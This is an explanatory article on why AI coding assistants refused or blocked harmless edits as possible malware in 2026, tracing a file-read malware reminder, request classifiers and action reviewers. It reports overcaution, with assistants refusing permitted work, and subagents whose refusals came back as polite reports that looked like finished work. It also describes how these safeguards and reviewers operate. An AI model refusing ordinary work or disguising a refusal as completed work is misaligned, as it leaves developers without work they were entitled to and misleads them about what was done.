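# Why AI coding assistants refuse harmless code as possible malware

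## The parts of a coding assistant that can stop a request

An AI coding assistant is a program that uses a large language model to read, write and run software for a developer. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two of the best known. Both companies build in safeguards against people who want help with malware or breaking into computers. Since 2025, and far more often since April 2026, developers have reported that these safeguards also catch ordinary programming work. The assistant refuses to edit a file or stops partway, or a weaker model takes over, because something in the project looked like hacking. A harmless request that ends this way is called a false positive.

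Several parts of a coding assistant can stop a request, and the results can look much the same to the developer. The easiest way to tell the parts apart is to follow one small task through the assistant.

### One edit, step by step

Suppose a developer maintains a small program that inventories an office's computers. One file defines a record called `Host`, which holds a machine's name, address and operating system. The developer, who wrote and owns the file, asks Claude Code to add a `last_seen` field to `Host`, a one-line change.

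The message goes first to the harness, the program that surrounds the model, sends it instructions and files, and carries out its actions. In Anthropic's glossary, Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it. Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* similarly describes OpenAI's Codex CLI as an application layer around a language model.

The harness adds other material to the developer's message before sending it to the model. It starts with the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message and that Claude Code sends again with every request. The harness then adds the project's own instructions (which developers keep in a file called CLAUDE.md), notes saved from earlier sessions, and the state of the project's version control. Some of this material takes the form of system reminders, which are short instructions or notes that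 the harness inserts into the conversation during a session, for example when a file changes on disk. The model's context is everything available to it when it answers, including all of this material, the messages, the files and the results of earlier actions.

The model has not yet read the file, so it cannot make the edit. *Claude Code CLI System Prompt*, a copy of the prompt from early 2026, includes a rule against proposing changes to unread code. The model therefore responds first with a tool call to read the file. The harness opens the file and sends the contents back in a second request, sometimes with a reminder. The model then responds with the edit, again as a tool call. The harness applies the edit and reports the result in a third request, and the model writes a short reply confirming that the field is there. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes this as a loop of gathering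 context, acting and verifying, which can take dozens of actions on a larger job.

Even a one-line change usually takes three requests to the model. Each request includes the conversation so far, so the safeguards recheck any earlier text that resembles hacking.

On bigger jobs the model may also start a subagent, a second copy of itself that does part of the task with its own shorter context and returns a summary. Unless the harness gives the subagent a copy of the conversation, it sees only what the main model put in the assignment, so it may not have the developer's earlier explanation that the program is an office inventory.

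### Five places where the edit can stop

The first is an instruction from the harness to refuse certain kinds of work, which can appear in a system prompt or a reminder. The early 2026 system prompt has one for destructive techniques and for evading detection with malicious intent, and Claude Code has also added a reminder about malware to files as the model reads them. The text is fixed before anyone knows which file will be open, so it cannot reflect what `Host` is for or who owns it. It stops the edit only if the model reads it as a reason to decline.

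The model's trained judgement can stop the edit without any instruction to do so, because training teaches a model to turn down some requests. The model can use the whole context, including the file, so it has more information about the code than most of the other safeguards. But it has no information from outside the context, so it cannot verify a developer's claim such as "this is my own program", which an attacker could type just as easily.

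A request classifier is a separate AI system that screens the model's inputs or outputs and can block them. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the classifiers on Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 run on every user request and review everything the model reads, including files, memory and web search results, so text the developer never typed can trigger them. Anthropic's *Model configuration* states that this can happen on the first request of a session, because that request already includes the CLAUDE.md file and the version control status. A repository that contains security material can therefore trigger the classifier before the developer has asked for anything unusual. Anthropic is also adding signals about how far it trusts an account to these checks. That may help a developer with a good record, but a trusted account doesn't prove who owns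 a particular file.

An action reviewer checks each of the assistant's actions, such as running a command or pushing code, before it happens. Claude Code has one in its auto mode, where a second model approves or blocks actions in place of the user. The review requests that Claude Code itself sends include the user's messages, the CLAUDE.md file and most tool calls, but not the results of those calls. Anthropic omits the results so that hostile text in a file or web page has no direct way to steer the reviewer. As a result, the reviewer has to assess a command without the file contents that led to it.

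The `Host` edit would not reach the action reviewer, because auto mode allows ordinary edits inside the working directory, and most file reads, without review. If the developer then asked the assistant to run the tests, that command would normally go to review unless one of the developer's own rules already allowed it. Even then, the reviewer is unlikely to raise a false alarm about malware. Its default list of blocked actions mostly covers damage and exposure, such as force-pushing over shared code, deleting files that existed before the session, or sending secrets outside, and Anthropic's defaults explicitly allow writing security-related code as part of a task.

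The vendor can also act against a user's account, which makes every later request fail or slow down, whatever it contains. ConductAtlas' *Account Suspension and Termination Without Notice*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's usage policy, lists throttling, suspension and permanent termination among the possible consequences. OpenAI also bans accounts. When deciding whether to act, the vendor can consider what a user has sent over time, which a check on a single request cannot do, but it still cannot see directly whose code the user was working on.

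A request can also fail for reasons that have little to do with suspected malware. Anthropic's list of Claude Code error messages includes one from a policy check that an employer can set up for its staff, and one from a filter on the model's output, which mentions a content policy. In manual mode, the user can reject an edit.

### Malware, and code that serves both sides

Malware is software written to damage a computer, spy on its user or take control of it without the owner's consent. Ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment for the key, is a familiar example. This definition depends on purpose and consent, which source code doesn't reliably show. For example, an administrator's inventory and the program that controls a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) both have to store when each machine last reported in, so both could use exactly the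 same `Host` record.

Many security tools and techniques are dual use, meaning that they help both to defend computer systems and to attack them. An attacker can use an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw in other software, to break in, and a defender can use it to check that a repair has closed the flaw. A program that tries common passwords against a login page finds accounts with weak passwords, whether an attacker or a defender runs it. Companies hire penetration testers to attack their systems, and the testers need many of the same tools as criminals.

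For dual-use tools such as exploits and credential testers, the early 2026 system prompt requires "clear authorization context", meaning a penetration test, a hacking competition, security research or defensive work. This is a sensible requirement for somebody who wants an exploit, but the model cannot verify what the user says, so a dishonest user can lie. And a developer who is adding a field to an inventory has no reason to mention authorization, so if the code happens to look suspicious, the reassuring context will be missing.

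Vendors accept some of these errors because their models have become capable enough to help attackers. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with automated checks on every request because, as Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) explain in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, the skills that make the model useful could also help someone build cyberattacks. They call the safeguards "deliberately conservative" and say that Anthropic tuned them first for robustness, so benign technical work sometimes sets them off.

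Anthropic adjusts these safeguards to each model's capability, so a stronger model can have stricter ones. When the classifiers flag a cybersecurity request on Opus 5.5, Claude Code can pass it to the older Opus 4.8, which Anthropic calls fallback. The company says that exploit generation, penetration testing and searching for vulnerabilities in compiled programs may trigger this, but that secure coding, and even scanning source code for vulnerabilities, should still go through. By that description, a classifier that stops a one-line change to an inventory record has clearly made a mistake.

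### Refusals and blocks

A refusal happens when the model itself declines to help, often with a reason or an offer to do something else. In a block, a separate system stops the request or the answer, whatever the model would have done. An instruction from the harness and the model's trained judgement can both lead to refusals, while request classifiers and action reviewers produce blocks. A classifier's block ends the model's answer or prevents it from starting, whereas an action reviewer stops only the one action, and the model receives the reason and can try another route.

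The wording on the screen is sometimes enough to tell a refusal from a block. In *Claude opus 4.7*, a thread on the forum of the code editor Cursor, a user reported asking to change a flag from true to false and getting a notice that Anthropic's usage policy had blocked the request, which indicates a block. A reply in another Cursor thread, *We are unable to complete this request because it was blocked*, attributed a similar message to Anthropic's safety systems for the selected model, which would mean that the editor itself was not the source of the block.

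Software that sends requests to Claude directly through Anthropic's API gets a more precise signal. Every successful response includes a stop reason, a field that records why the output ended. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* gives the value as "end_turn" when the model finishes normally and "tool_use" when it is calling a tool, as it does to read the `Host` file. The value is "refusal" when a safety classifier declines a request. That response still has the ordinary HTTP success code, so a program that checks only for errors will miss the refusal.

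The name is unfortunate, since what the API labels a "refusal" here is a block. A second field gives the category of the classifier that fired. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists five:

| Category | What the request could involve |
|---|---|
| `cyber` | Cyber harm, such as malware or exploit development |
| `bio` | Biological harm, such as dangerous laboratory methods |
| `frontier_llm` | Development of competing AI models |
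| `reasoning_extraction` | Getting the model to reproduce its internal reasoning |
| `general_harms` | Other areas of the usage policy |

Anthropic notes that benign cybersecurity work can also trigger the `cyber` classifier. When a classifier stops a request before any output, the company charges for it only in categories where it measures few false positives. As of September 2026, those were `bio`, `frontier_llm` and `reasoning_extraction`, but not `cyber`, which suggests that false positives may be more common in that category.

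Anthropic's documents give conflicting accounts of how the API reports the model's own refusals. In June 2026 Bricken and colleagues wrote that these refusals, like classifier blocks, arrive with the stop reason "refusal", and that the category shows which classifier was responsible for a block. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, which covers models released since then, lists the model's own refusals as standard text responses and reserves the special stop reason for classifiers. The later account is probably the better guide to current models. If it is right, when the model refuses a developer's `Host` edit, the refusal arrives as text that looks to the software like any other finished answer.

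On either account, a named category points to a classifier, but an empty one is less conclusive. Anthropic describes an empty category as a normal value for a classifier decision that matches no named category. *Fallbacks*, documentation from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) for its model-testing software, also allows for a missing category. A refusal in plain text doesn't show whether the model was following an instruction from the harness or its own training. Distinguishing the two requires changing either the instruction or the model while keeping the other the same, then comparing the results.

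## What users reported

Developers who complain about a refusal have rarely run such a comparison. They post what appeared on the screen, often with a guess at the cause and sometimes with a request number or part of a transcript. The reports from April 2026, when complaints about Claude Code rose sharply, describe several problems, ranging from odd remarks about malware to an assistant that had become unusable.

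### Remarks, refusals and blocks

In the mildest cases, Claude Code does the work but adds remarks such as "Own bug file — not malware". A Hacker News thread about this behaviour from April 2026 is titled "Claude Code Opus 4.7 keeps checking on malware". Opus 4.7 was then Anthropic's newest publicly released model. Users who reported worse problems there included the developer of a scraper (a program that collects data from websites), someone whose cookie extension Claude had refused to work on, and someone who had asked for a patch to a bug in open-source software but didn't get one.

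In *Opus 4.7 Part 2*, the blogger thezvi collected reactions to the model, including Clay Schubiner's complaint that it was "over tuned for cyber security." Schubiner pointed to a string of malware checks, but later found the problem fixed. As thezvi understood it, some deployments had been inserting a malware warning where it was obviously not needed, and Anthropic had since corrected the bug.

The correction doesn't seem to have reached everyone. In *Regression*, a Hacker News thread from late April, a developer described using Claude Managed Agents, a service for which Anthropic supplies the harness, to generate code in an employer's repository. The agent read the files, spent time and money analysing them for malware and concluded they were harmless, but then declined to write any code and quit. The developer blamed an instruction that came with every file, and complained that Anthropic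 charged for each failed session. Another participant had less trouble because Claude accepted that the code was not malware and stopped scanning those files.

A refusal can also look like finished work. rentierdigital's *Opus 4.7 Refuses to Edit Code It Just Read* describes subagents that read a few files and then, instead of making the edit, return a polite report explaining that they have been instructed not to augment the code and cannot continue. There is no error or timeout, so a developer who has given a large job to several subagents may not notice the missing edits until later.

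*I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content* (2026) describes asking Claude Code in April to pick out interesting patterns in the new configuration options for git hooks, which are scripts that the version control program git runs automatically at certain moments. Claude Code returned an error instead of an answer. According to the error message, the request had "triggered restrictions on violative cyber content" and was blocked under Anthropic's usage policy.

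That wording at least identifies the type of harm the safeguards were checking for. The message Cursor users saw that month mentioned only the usage policy, so developers could tell that something had blocked their request, but not whether malware had anything to do with it.

### Before and after Opus 4.7

Some of these blocks began before the release of Claude Opus 4.7, the model usually blamed for them. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reported the release on 16 April. In the first days of that month, according to the technology site PiunikaWeb, security researchers had already found that Claude Code was suddenly blocking work it had done a few days earlier. One of them, Tim Becker, tried to resume several exploit development sessions and got the "violative cyber content" error every time.

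The safeguards recheck the conversation with each request, so once something had set them off, even a simple follow-up could fail, and the researcher then had to start a new session. A bug report of 5 April described Claude Code's agents failing when they found security-related content in a codebase. The developer Theo reported that Claude Code gave an error when asked to analyse its own source code.

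After 16 April, people with no connection to security made similar complaints. In the Cursor forum's main thread on the subject, *Opus 4.7 "blocked under Anthropic's Usage Policy"*, the first poster had worked on an internal software project with Opus 4.6 for weeks without trouble, but got the usage policy error with every action after switching to Opus 4.7. Another participant was making a web calculator. A third was working on a scheduler for an industrial assembly line and gave up when Opus 4.7 blocked the message "hello!".

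*Claude opus 4.7*, a report of a block on changing a flag from true to false, belongs to the same wave. The user listed two other edits that had failed, making a test expect the opposite result and writing "Hello, world!", and added that the same prompt failed more and more often when repeated. Cursor still worked some of the time. The report includes a request number that would let the companies look up what happened, but it gives outsiders little information. It doesn't describe the project or the earlier conversation, and the model is slightly unclear because the user entered "claude-opus-4-5 (opus 4.7)" in the model field.

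A member of Cursor's staff replied in the main thread that the message came from Anthropic's content moderation and that Cursor was only passing it on. The staff member added that Opus 4.7 had stricter cyber safeguards than 4.6, and that a harmless prompt could fail because of the rest of the chat or the codebase. They advised users to switch to another model or, for legitimate security work, to ask Anthropic for an exemption.

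In the scheduler developer's case, something other than "hello!" probably triggered the filter. Another participant found that Opus 4.7 kept blocking the prompt "Go ahead.", which they had sent to approve a plan the model had proposed. Reports like these are easy to quote because the prompt is so innocent, but they omit most of what the safeguards checked.

One user did not accept Cursor's explanation and blamed the way the editor worked with Opus, because the error came up when the agent tried to ask a question or open a file. The evidence in the thread mostly favours Cursor's account. One person who found every interaction with Opus 4.7 blocked was running a version of the editor built on 9 April, a week before the model came out, so an update to the installed program could not have caused the problem, though a change on Cursor's servers might have.

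### Work that a vendor might question

Some of the reported refusals are much more clearly mistakes than others. If the users' descriptions are complete, there is no plausible reason to block a calculator or an assembly line scheduler. Git hooks are nearly as harmless, although an attacker could use one to run code on a developer's machine.

Becker's exploit development, by contrast, is exactly what Anthropic's cyber safeguards are meant to catch. It may well have been defensive, and PiunikaWeb reports Becker's argument that serious attackers run their own models and would not waste a valuable exploit by showing it to Anthropic. But a block here can hinder a defender even when the safeguards are working as intended.

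Several other cases fall in between. Cookies often keep people logged in to websites, so an extension that reads them could be a convenience for its owner or a way to steal other people's accounts. A scraper may collect public prices or harvest personal data. In the *Regression* thread, one participant wanted Claude Code to write tests containing mild exploits, to find out whether a program was vulnerable. That is sound engineering practice, and the participant found it somewhat ironic that people criticise AI-written code as insecure while the guardrails hinder developers who try to secure it.

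One Cursor user concluded that Opus 4.7 had been right to block their request but that the block was "badly communicated". The user was helping with a system that used AI to analyse surveillance camera footage, and had tested a prompt that used one bias to counteract another. Without that background, the request could look like an attempt to build bias into the system. The same user later reported trouble with tasks involving credentials on a private network, where the model's output could look as if it exposed passwords and keys.

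Whether Becker's sessions count as false positives depends on whether the test is what the user actually intended or what the safeguards could reasonably infer from the request. Most complaints don't include enough detail to apply either test.

### Counting the complaints

The technology site The Register counted complaints in Claude Code's public bug tracker on GitHub. SC Media's summary of the article, *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints*, puts the count at over 30 reports in April 2026 of seemingly benign content being flagged as a policy violation. It describes a dramatic escalation since October 2025, but the size of the increase is uncertain because the summary gives no earlier monthly totals and does not explain how The Register chose which reports to include.

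The count also includes cases other than malware. SC Media's examples include prompts in Russian, tasks in computational structural biology, and teaching material for a cybersecurity lab. The biology tasks may well have triggered a different classifier from the one that detects hacking.

The independent developer yurukusa, who tracks Claude Code's bugs and sells a digest about them, made a second count covering a later and much shorter period, and found more than 25 open reports of the same general kind filed between 18 and 27 May. In some, the prompt that failed was just "hi", and some users found that an identical prompt failed once and then went through. An automated GitHub account had sorted some of the reports into at least three chains of duplicates, so there were fewer distinct problems than reports. The report about the true-to-false flag is also duplicated on Cursor's forum, where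 it appears as its own topic and, with the same request number, in the main thread.

Neither figure is much use without knowing how many bug reports users were filing overall. GitHub numbers bug reports and proposed code changes in a single sequence, so the numbers and dates in yurukusa's list allow a rough estimate.

| Period | New entries in the tracker | Entries per day |
|---|---|---|
| August to November 2025 (exact days unknown) | about 4,500 | roughly 40 to 70 |
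| 3 January to 3 March 2026 | about 14,400 | 240 |
| 3 March to 12 April 2026 | about 16,400 | 410 |
| 12 April to 18 May 2026 | about 13,400 | 370 |

The list has some errors (yurukusa puts one report in September 2025, although its number belongs in January 2026), but a few wrong dates can't explain a trend this large. By this estimate, the tracker was growing at least five times as fast in April as in the previous autumn. A complaint that was reported five times a month in autumn 2025 would have been reported at least 25 times a month by April even if the software had not changed. So a rise from a handful of reports to about 30 would be weak evidence that the safeguards had become worse.

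The 30 or so complaints in April made up about one in 400 of that month's new entries. Neither figure measures how often Claude Code fails, because most people who hit a false positive never file a report.

The before-and-after cases are better evidence of a change. Growth in the number of users cannot explain why someone who worked on the same project for weeks with Opus 4.6 then gets an error on every action with Opus 4.7. Several people on Cursor's forum described errors that began suddenly like this, and Cursor's staff confirmed that the safeguards had become stricter.

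### What the reports can establish

A detailed report is good evidence that a symptom exists. The exact text of an error is especially useful because it can connect cases that look unrelated. Becker's exploit sessions and the question about git hooks both produced the phrase "violative cyber content", which suggests that the same kind of safeguard stopped both. But error text can also mislead. Cursor users posted technical details in which a block by Anthropic had the code "ERROR_OPENAI", presumably a leftover label in the editor.

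The earliest known report of a problem also gives the latest date it could have begun. PiunikaWeb's account shows that not all the blocks started with Opus 4.7. yurukusa wrote that the usage policy classifier "began over-triggering" on 18 May, the date of the first report in that collection, but the Cursor users had been complaining about the same error a month earlier.

User reports can't establish how often assistants refuse harmless code, because people are more likely to post when a refusal has disrupted their work than when the assistant works normally. One user quoted by thezvi had seen no refusals from Opus 4.7, noted that others claimed to get one on almost every request, and asked to see full transcripts. These users could both be right, because a safeguard that reacts to the contents of a repository will affect some developers constantly and others not at all.

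Measuring a refusal rate requires sending a known set of requests and counting the refusals. Lech Mazur, whose results thezvi also quoted, did this with several benchmarks. Opus 4.7 refused more than half of the questions in an extended version of the New York Times puzzle Connections, and 13% of the prompts in a test of short-story writing. These rates show that the model's deployment had a problem with harmless requests that went beyond a few unlucky users, but they come from puzzles and fiction, so they cannot be applied to programming. According to thezvi, Anthropic maintained in the Opus 4.7 model card that the model did not refuse too much. The two findings may be compatible if Anthropic tested the model without the separate systems that can block a request.

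Working out the cause from user reports is even harder, as another dispute from the same weeks shows. In the spring of 2026, many developers complained that Claude had become worse at programming. Fortune (2026) described a backlash from some of Anthropic's heaviest users as the company was trying to serve a new wave of customers. An AMD director wrote in a widely shared post that Claude could no longer be trusted with complex engineering, and Axios reported speculation that Anthropic had deliberately scaled the model back.

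Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traced the complaints to three changes in its products: a different default for how much the model reasons, a caching change that discarded earlier reasoning, and a system prompt instruction to be less wordy. Customers who used the model directly through the API were unaffected. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that the complaints had been "grounded in real problems", although the models had not caused them.

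Developers who complained about malware refusals could have made the same mistake. Opus 4.7 came out on 16 April, and Anthropic's *Changelog* lists new versions of Claude Code on 17 and 18 April. A developer who first saw a refusal that weekend may have been using both a new model and a new version of Claude Code, and could easily have blamed the wrong one.

New reporters also tend to adopt popular explanations, so a hundred people repeating one do not amount to a hundred independent diagnoses. rentierdigital writes of "hundreds of issues" and attributes them to three sentences that Anthropic attaches to files. The article also cites a Register headline calling Opus 4.7 an "overzealous query cop". If the headline comes from the article that SC Media summarised, it concerns blocks by a classifier, which can be explained without those three sentences. Some participants in the *Regression* thread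 suggested that Anthropic benefited from the wasted usage, and one user on Cursor's forum wondered whether Anthropic was trying to drive people away from the editor and towards its own product. None of them offered evidence of a motive.

Users were still guessing at motives in November 2026. Pearl (2026), in *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'*, reported that Pietro Schirano, a developer who says he was once an Anthropic contractor, had accused Claude models of trying to sabotage machine learning research "at every stage". Anthropic spokesperson Edwin Wee Arbus replied that the company does not degrade answers about AI research when the model is serving users, but added that it had limited some of Claude Fable 5.2's AI research skills during training. Schirano may therefore have noticed a real restriction but misunderstood how it worked.

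## The malware instruction added to every file read

Many developers who hit refusals in April 2026 blamed a short system reminder about malware that Claude Code attached to files as the model read them. This explanation is easier to check than most because anyone could download the program containing the reminder, and several people copied out the text. Read literally, the reminder forbids the model to edit any file it has opened, and the model interpreted it that way in some sessions.

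### From the system prompt to the files

The rule behind the reminder goes back to the early days of Claude Code. *Unminified prompts and tool definitions for Claude Code*, by the GitHub user transitive-bullshit, reproduces the prompts of version 0.2.9, a beta release from early 2025. The system prompt required the model to refuse to write or explain code that someone might use maliciously, even if the user said the purpose was educational. If the files seemed related to malware, the model had to refuse to improve, explain or interact with them at all.

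A second paragraph had the model judge the project by its file names and directory structure before starting work. If the project looked malicious, the model had to refuse even innocent-sounding requests, such as explaining the code or making it faster. Both paragraphs appear near the start of the prompt and again at the end. The prompt also discouraged the model from giving reasons when it declined, on the ground that this comes across as "preachy and annoying". A developer whose harmless project had a suspicious name could therefore get a one- or two-sentence refusal with no explanation.

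These rules were crude, and they would have stopped a security researcher from getting a malware sample explained. But they required the model to refuse only if the files seemed related to malware.

Anthropic later relaxed the system prompt. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025) compared the prompt before and after the release of Claude Code 2.0 that September and found mostly small edits. It had shrunk from 188 lines to 169, partly because Anthropic had removed some stopgap instructions that it seemed to have trained into the new model. By 9 December, the date of the copy in *Claude Code System Prompt* (2025), Anthropic had replaced the blanket refusal with the rules on authorised security work and destructive techniques that were still there in early 2026.

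The reminder still reflects the worry about innocent requests on malicious files. Bug report 17601, which dates from January 2026 judging by its number, describes 32 days of these reminders, so Claude Code must have been adding them for some time before Opus 4.7 came out in April.

Attaching the rule to files also brought it to subagents. In version 0.2.9, subagents had their own, much shorter prompt, which didn't include a malware rule. A reminder attached to a file's contents reaches any copy of the model that opens the file, including a subagent with little other information about the project.

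### One sentence with two readings

The reminder has four sentences, which a commenter on Hacker News quoted in full. Under the first, whenever the model reads a file, it should "consider whether it would be considered malware". According to the second, the model can and should analyse malware and explain what the malware is doing. The third, which caused the trouble, reads "But you MUST refuse to improve or augment the code." Under the last, the model can still analyse existing code, write reports and answer questions about the code's behaviour.

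Piebald (2026), a company that makes software for developers, publishes a list of the prompts it extracts from each Claude Code release. The list for version 2.1.114, dated 17 April, includes this reminder under the name "Malware analysis after Read tool call", at 87 tokens (the word fragments that models process). The quoted text has 51 words, which fits that length reasonably well. rentierdigital.xyz describes a slightly different text of three sentences, but both versions have the same problem.

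"The code" is ambiguous. It could mean the malware mentioned in the previous sentence, in which case the model has to refuse only if the file is malicious. Piebald's description of the reminder, "Instructions for analyzing malware without improving or augmenting it", follows this reading. But "the code" could also mean whatever file the model has just read, in which case the model has to refuse every time, whether or not the file is malware.

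Anthropic can't have intended the second reading, because Claude Code's system prompt also told the model not to propose changes to code it hadn't read. If the model may edit a file only after reading it, and may not edit any file it has read, it can never edit an existing file, and editing existing files is most of what people use a coding assistant for. A person given these instructions would probably notice the absurdity and work out what the author meant.

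The wording gives some support to each side. "But" contrasts the refusal with the permission to analyse malware, which suggests that both sentences are about malware. The last sentence permits the analysis of "existing code" in general, which suggests that the ban on improvements also covers all code. The capital letters don't resolve the ambiguity, because they emphasise the refusal but not the condition.

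The system prompt may have made things worse. CodeDocs Vault's *Prompts and Guardrails (verbatim)*, a third-party copy of Claude Code's 2026 prompts, includes an explanation that the tags around system reminders contain information from the system and "bear no direct relation" to the tool results in which they appear. That fits a reminder about an unfinished to-do list, which can turn up next to any file, but the malware reminder makes sense only in relation to the file it comes with. A model that applied this explanation to the malware reminder would have less reason to connect "the code" with one suspicious file and more reason to treat the ban as a standing rule.

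According to rentierdigital.xyz, issue 53207 in Claude Code's bug tracker shows a model splitting the reminder into two separate rules, one to analyse whether the code was malware and another not to modify any code. The second rule did not depend on the result of the first.

Commenters on Hacker News disagreed about whose mistake this was. One complained that there was "literally no 'if' in the entire prompt" and wondered how the text had passed review. Another blamed Claude's reading comprehension, but added that Anthropic shouldn't test it on every file, especially when a bias towards safety favours the wrong answer. Both have a point. The intended meaning can be worked out, but when it is unclear whether a rule applies, a model will often err on the side of caution, which here means refusing the work. Opus 4.7 also seems to have followed the text more literally than earlier models did.

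Putting the condition first removes the ambiguity. Anthropic could have written, "If this file appears to be malware, you may analyse it but must not improve it. Otherwise, continue with the user's task." For the one-line change to the `Host` record, the original reminder leaves the model to determine whether the ban applies even after it classifies the office inventory as harmless. With the revised wording, the model makes the edit once it has classified the file as harmless.

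This would not help if the model wrongly decided that the inventory was malware, which is a different error. In the Managed Agents case in *Regression*, the agent had already concluded that the files were harmless when it refused to write any code, so better malware detection could not have prevented the refusal. A clearly placed "if" in the instruction probably would have prevented it.

### Five subagents on one project

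Issue 49363 is more useful than most reports about the reminder because it includes successes as well as failures. A developer using Claude Code 2.1.111 with Opus 4.7 set five subagents to work on the same harmless project. Three gave the reminder priority over their assignment and refused to make changes, while the other two completed their tasks. The main session received the same reminder, interpreted it charitably and kept working.

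According to rentierdigital.xyz, a literal interpreter applies the third sentence whatever the malware check finds. If Opus 4.7 always did this, the main session and all five subagents should have refused, but the results were mixed. The model seems instead to have been nearly balanced between two readings of the text, so that small differences in the task or chance decided which one it followed.

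The reporter estimated that 40–60% of subagents refuse, but five cases are too few to support such a narrow range. With three refusals out of five, the 95% confidence interval for the refusal rate runs from roughly 15% to 95%. That interval assumes the cases were independent, but the subagents worked on one project and got their assignments from the same main session. The rate on a different project could easily fall outside it.

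The experiment also didn't run the same five tasks without the reminder, so it can't show how many refusals the reminder caused. The best evidence of its effect is that the model cited it, which is suggestive, but a model's explanation of its own behaviour isn't always accurate.

A subagent might be more likely than the main session to refuse harmless code because it may have only its assignment to go on. The main session has the developer's own messages, which usually make it obvious that the developer wants changes to the code. The developer can also tell the main session that the code is not malware, as one user in the *Regression* thread did.

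The general-purpose subagent's other instructions are also short. Its prompt is 285 tokens long, according to Piebald, not counting its tools and assignment. Four file reads add 348 tokens of malware reminders. The main session's instructions are far longer, and most of them are written for a model that will be changing code.

The subagent's prompt requires it to end with a concise report for the main model to relay to the user, which may explain why the refusals looked so much like finished work. The reminder forbids improving the code but explicitly allows writing reports. A subagent that takes the ban literally can therefore satisfy part of both instructions by describing the files in a polite report.

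Claude Code's prompts tell the model to treat feedback from hooks, which are commands that users set up, as coming from the user, but describe reminder tags as information from the system. Another reminder in Piebald's April list goes further and tells Claude to treat these tags as "harness instructions". A subagent that put the malware reminder above its assignment may have been following this order of authority correctly, but it misunderstood what the reminder required.

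### The record of fixes

Anthropic more than once changed how Claude Code used the reminder, and developers have sometimes confused the dates. The sequence below combines release dates with bug report numbers.

| Date in 2026 | Version | Event |
|---|---|---|
| January | Not known | Issue 17601 describes thousands of reminders |
| Between 20 March and 17 April | 2.1.92 | Supposed fix for issue 47027 |
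| 16 April or soon after | 2.1.111 | Three of five subagents refuse in issue 49363 |
| 17 April | 2.1.114 | Piebald's list still includes the reminder |
| 22 April | 2.1.117 | Anthropic fixes malware warnings in some subagents |
| Late April | Managed Agents | A developer reports refusals on Hacker News |
| 22 June | 2.1.186 | The reminder is missing from Piebald's list |

According to one account, Anthropic fixed issue 47027, an earlier complaint about the reminder, in version 2.1.92. Piebald's archive dates version 2.1.81 to 20 March, and Anthropic's changelog dates version 2.1.113 to 17 April. Version 2.1.92 therefore came out between those dates, probably around the beginning of April, and not in February as the account says.

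The issue numbers also support this. Issue 49363 was filed no earlier than 16 April, when Opus 4.7 was released, and issue 47027 came about 2,300 entries before it. At the rate the tracker was growing, that is about six days, which would place issue 47027 around 10 April. The fix may therefore have come out before the complaint, which could happen if the person complaining was using an older version.

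The correct date puts Anthropic's first fix probably only two or three weeks before the problem returned in mid-April, and a new model came out near the end of that gap. The first fix may have been incomplete. A fix in February would have suggested instead that somebody had undone it after two months without trouble.

Anthropic's release notes for version 2.1.117 support this. They describe a fix for subagents "running a different model than the main agent", which had been "incorrectly flagging file reads with a malware warning". This makes most sense if Claude Code added the reminder only for some models and could apply the wrong setting to a subagent whose model differed from the main session's.

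Piebald extracts text from the compiled program, which is good evidence of the exact wording, but the company notes that Claude Code adds many of its prompts only under certain conditions. The supposed fix in 2.1.92 could therefore have switched the reminder off for the models then in use without deleting it, which would explain why it is still present in 2.1.114. A new model such as Opus 4.7 might then have received the reminder until someone changed the setting. The release notes don't confirm this, but it would explain why people suddenly noticed an old instruction.

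The fix of 22 April may not have covered issue 49363. In the notes, the fix applies only to subagents running a different model from the main agent, whereas Opus 4.7 is the only model named in the report. The developer in the *Regression* thread was still having trouble in late April, but was using Managed Agents, where updating Claude Code on a developer's own computer might not change anything. This developer believed a Hacker News discussion was the only reason Anthropic had addressed the problem before, and posted there hoping to get it fixed again.

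Bolt, a service that builds websites and apps with AI, had a similar problem. Its status page describes Opus 4.7 commenting on whether ordinary code was "malicious" or "benign", and sometimes pausing or failing to finish a task. Bolt called this a formatting issue in the model's output, advised customers to use Opus 4.6 or Sonnet in the meantime, and later deployed a fix. Bolt didn't name a cause, but the same reminder may have been responsible, because the remarks closely resemble those in Claude Code and a formatting problem alone wouldn't readily explain why the model brought up malware.

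The reminder seems to have gone by 22 June. Piebald's *Claude Code System Prompts* (2026), in the edition for version 2.1.186, has no malware entry between the entries for external tools and those for memory files, where it appeared in the April list. Piebald had recently expanded its coverage from 350 prompts to 515, so it is unlikely to have left the entry out by accident. Anthropic could have moved the instruction or reworded it beyond recognition, but the simplest explanation is that the company removed it from Claude Code in the nine weeks between the two lists. The archive covers only the program that developers install, so it doesn't show what happened in Managed Agents.

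### What the reminder cost

The best-known cost figures come from issue 17601. A developer recorded the traffic between Claude Code and Anthropic's servers and, according to rentierdigital.xyz, counted 10,040 reminders in 32 days. The reminders reportedly used about 5.3 million tokens, which cost $133.

These figures don't match the reminder's length. A total of 5.3 million tokens over 10,040 reminders is about 528 tokens each, about six times the 87 that Piebald lists. At 87 tokens each, the total would be about 870,000.

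The developer may have counted other system reminders as well. Piebald's April list has dozens, but most are under 150 tokens, so an ordinary mixture would not average 528. The average could be that high if the user spent a lot of time in plan mode, whose longest reminder has 1,297 tokens, or if the count included reminders that contain whole files.

Repetition could also explain the reported total. Every request includes the conversation so far, so a recording of the traffic contains the same reminder many times. If Claude Code sent each of the 10,040 reminders about six times on average, at 87 tokens each, they would add up to 5.2 million tokens, very close to the reported total. Six is a modest number for sessions that can take dozens of steps, so this explanation is plausible, but the match could be a coincidence.

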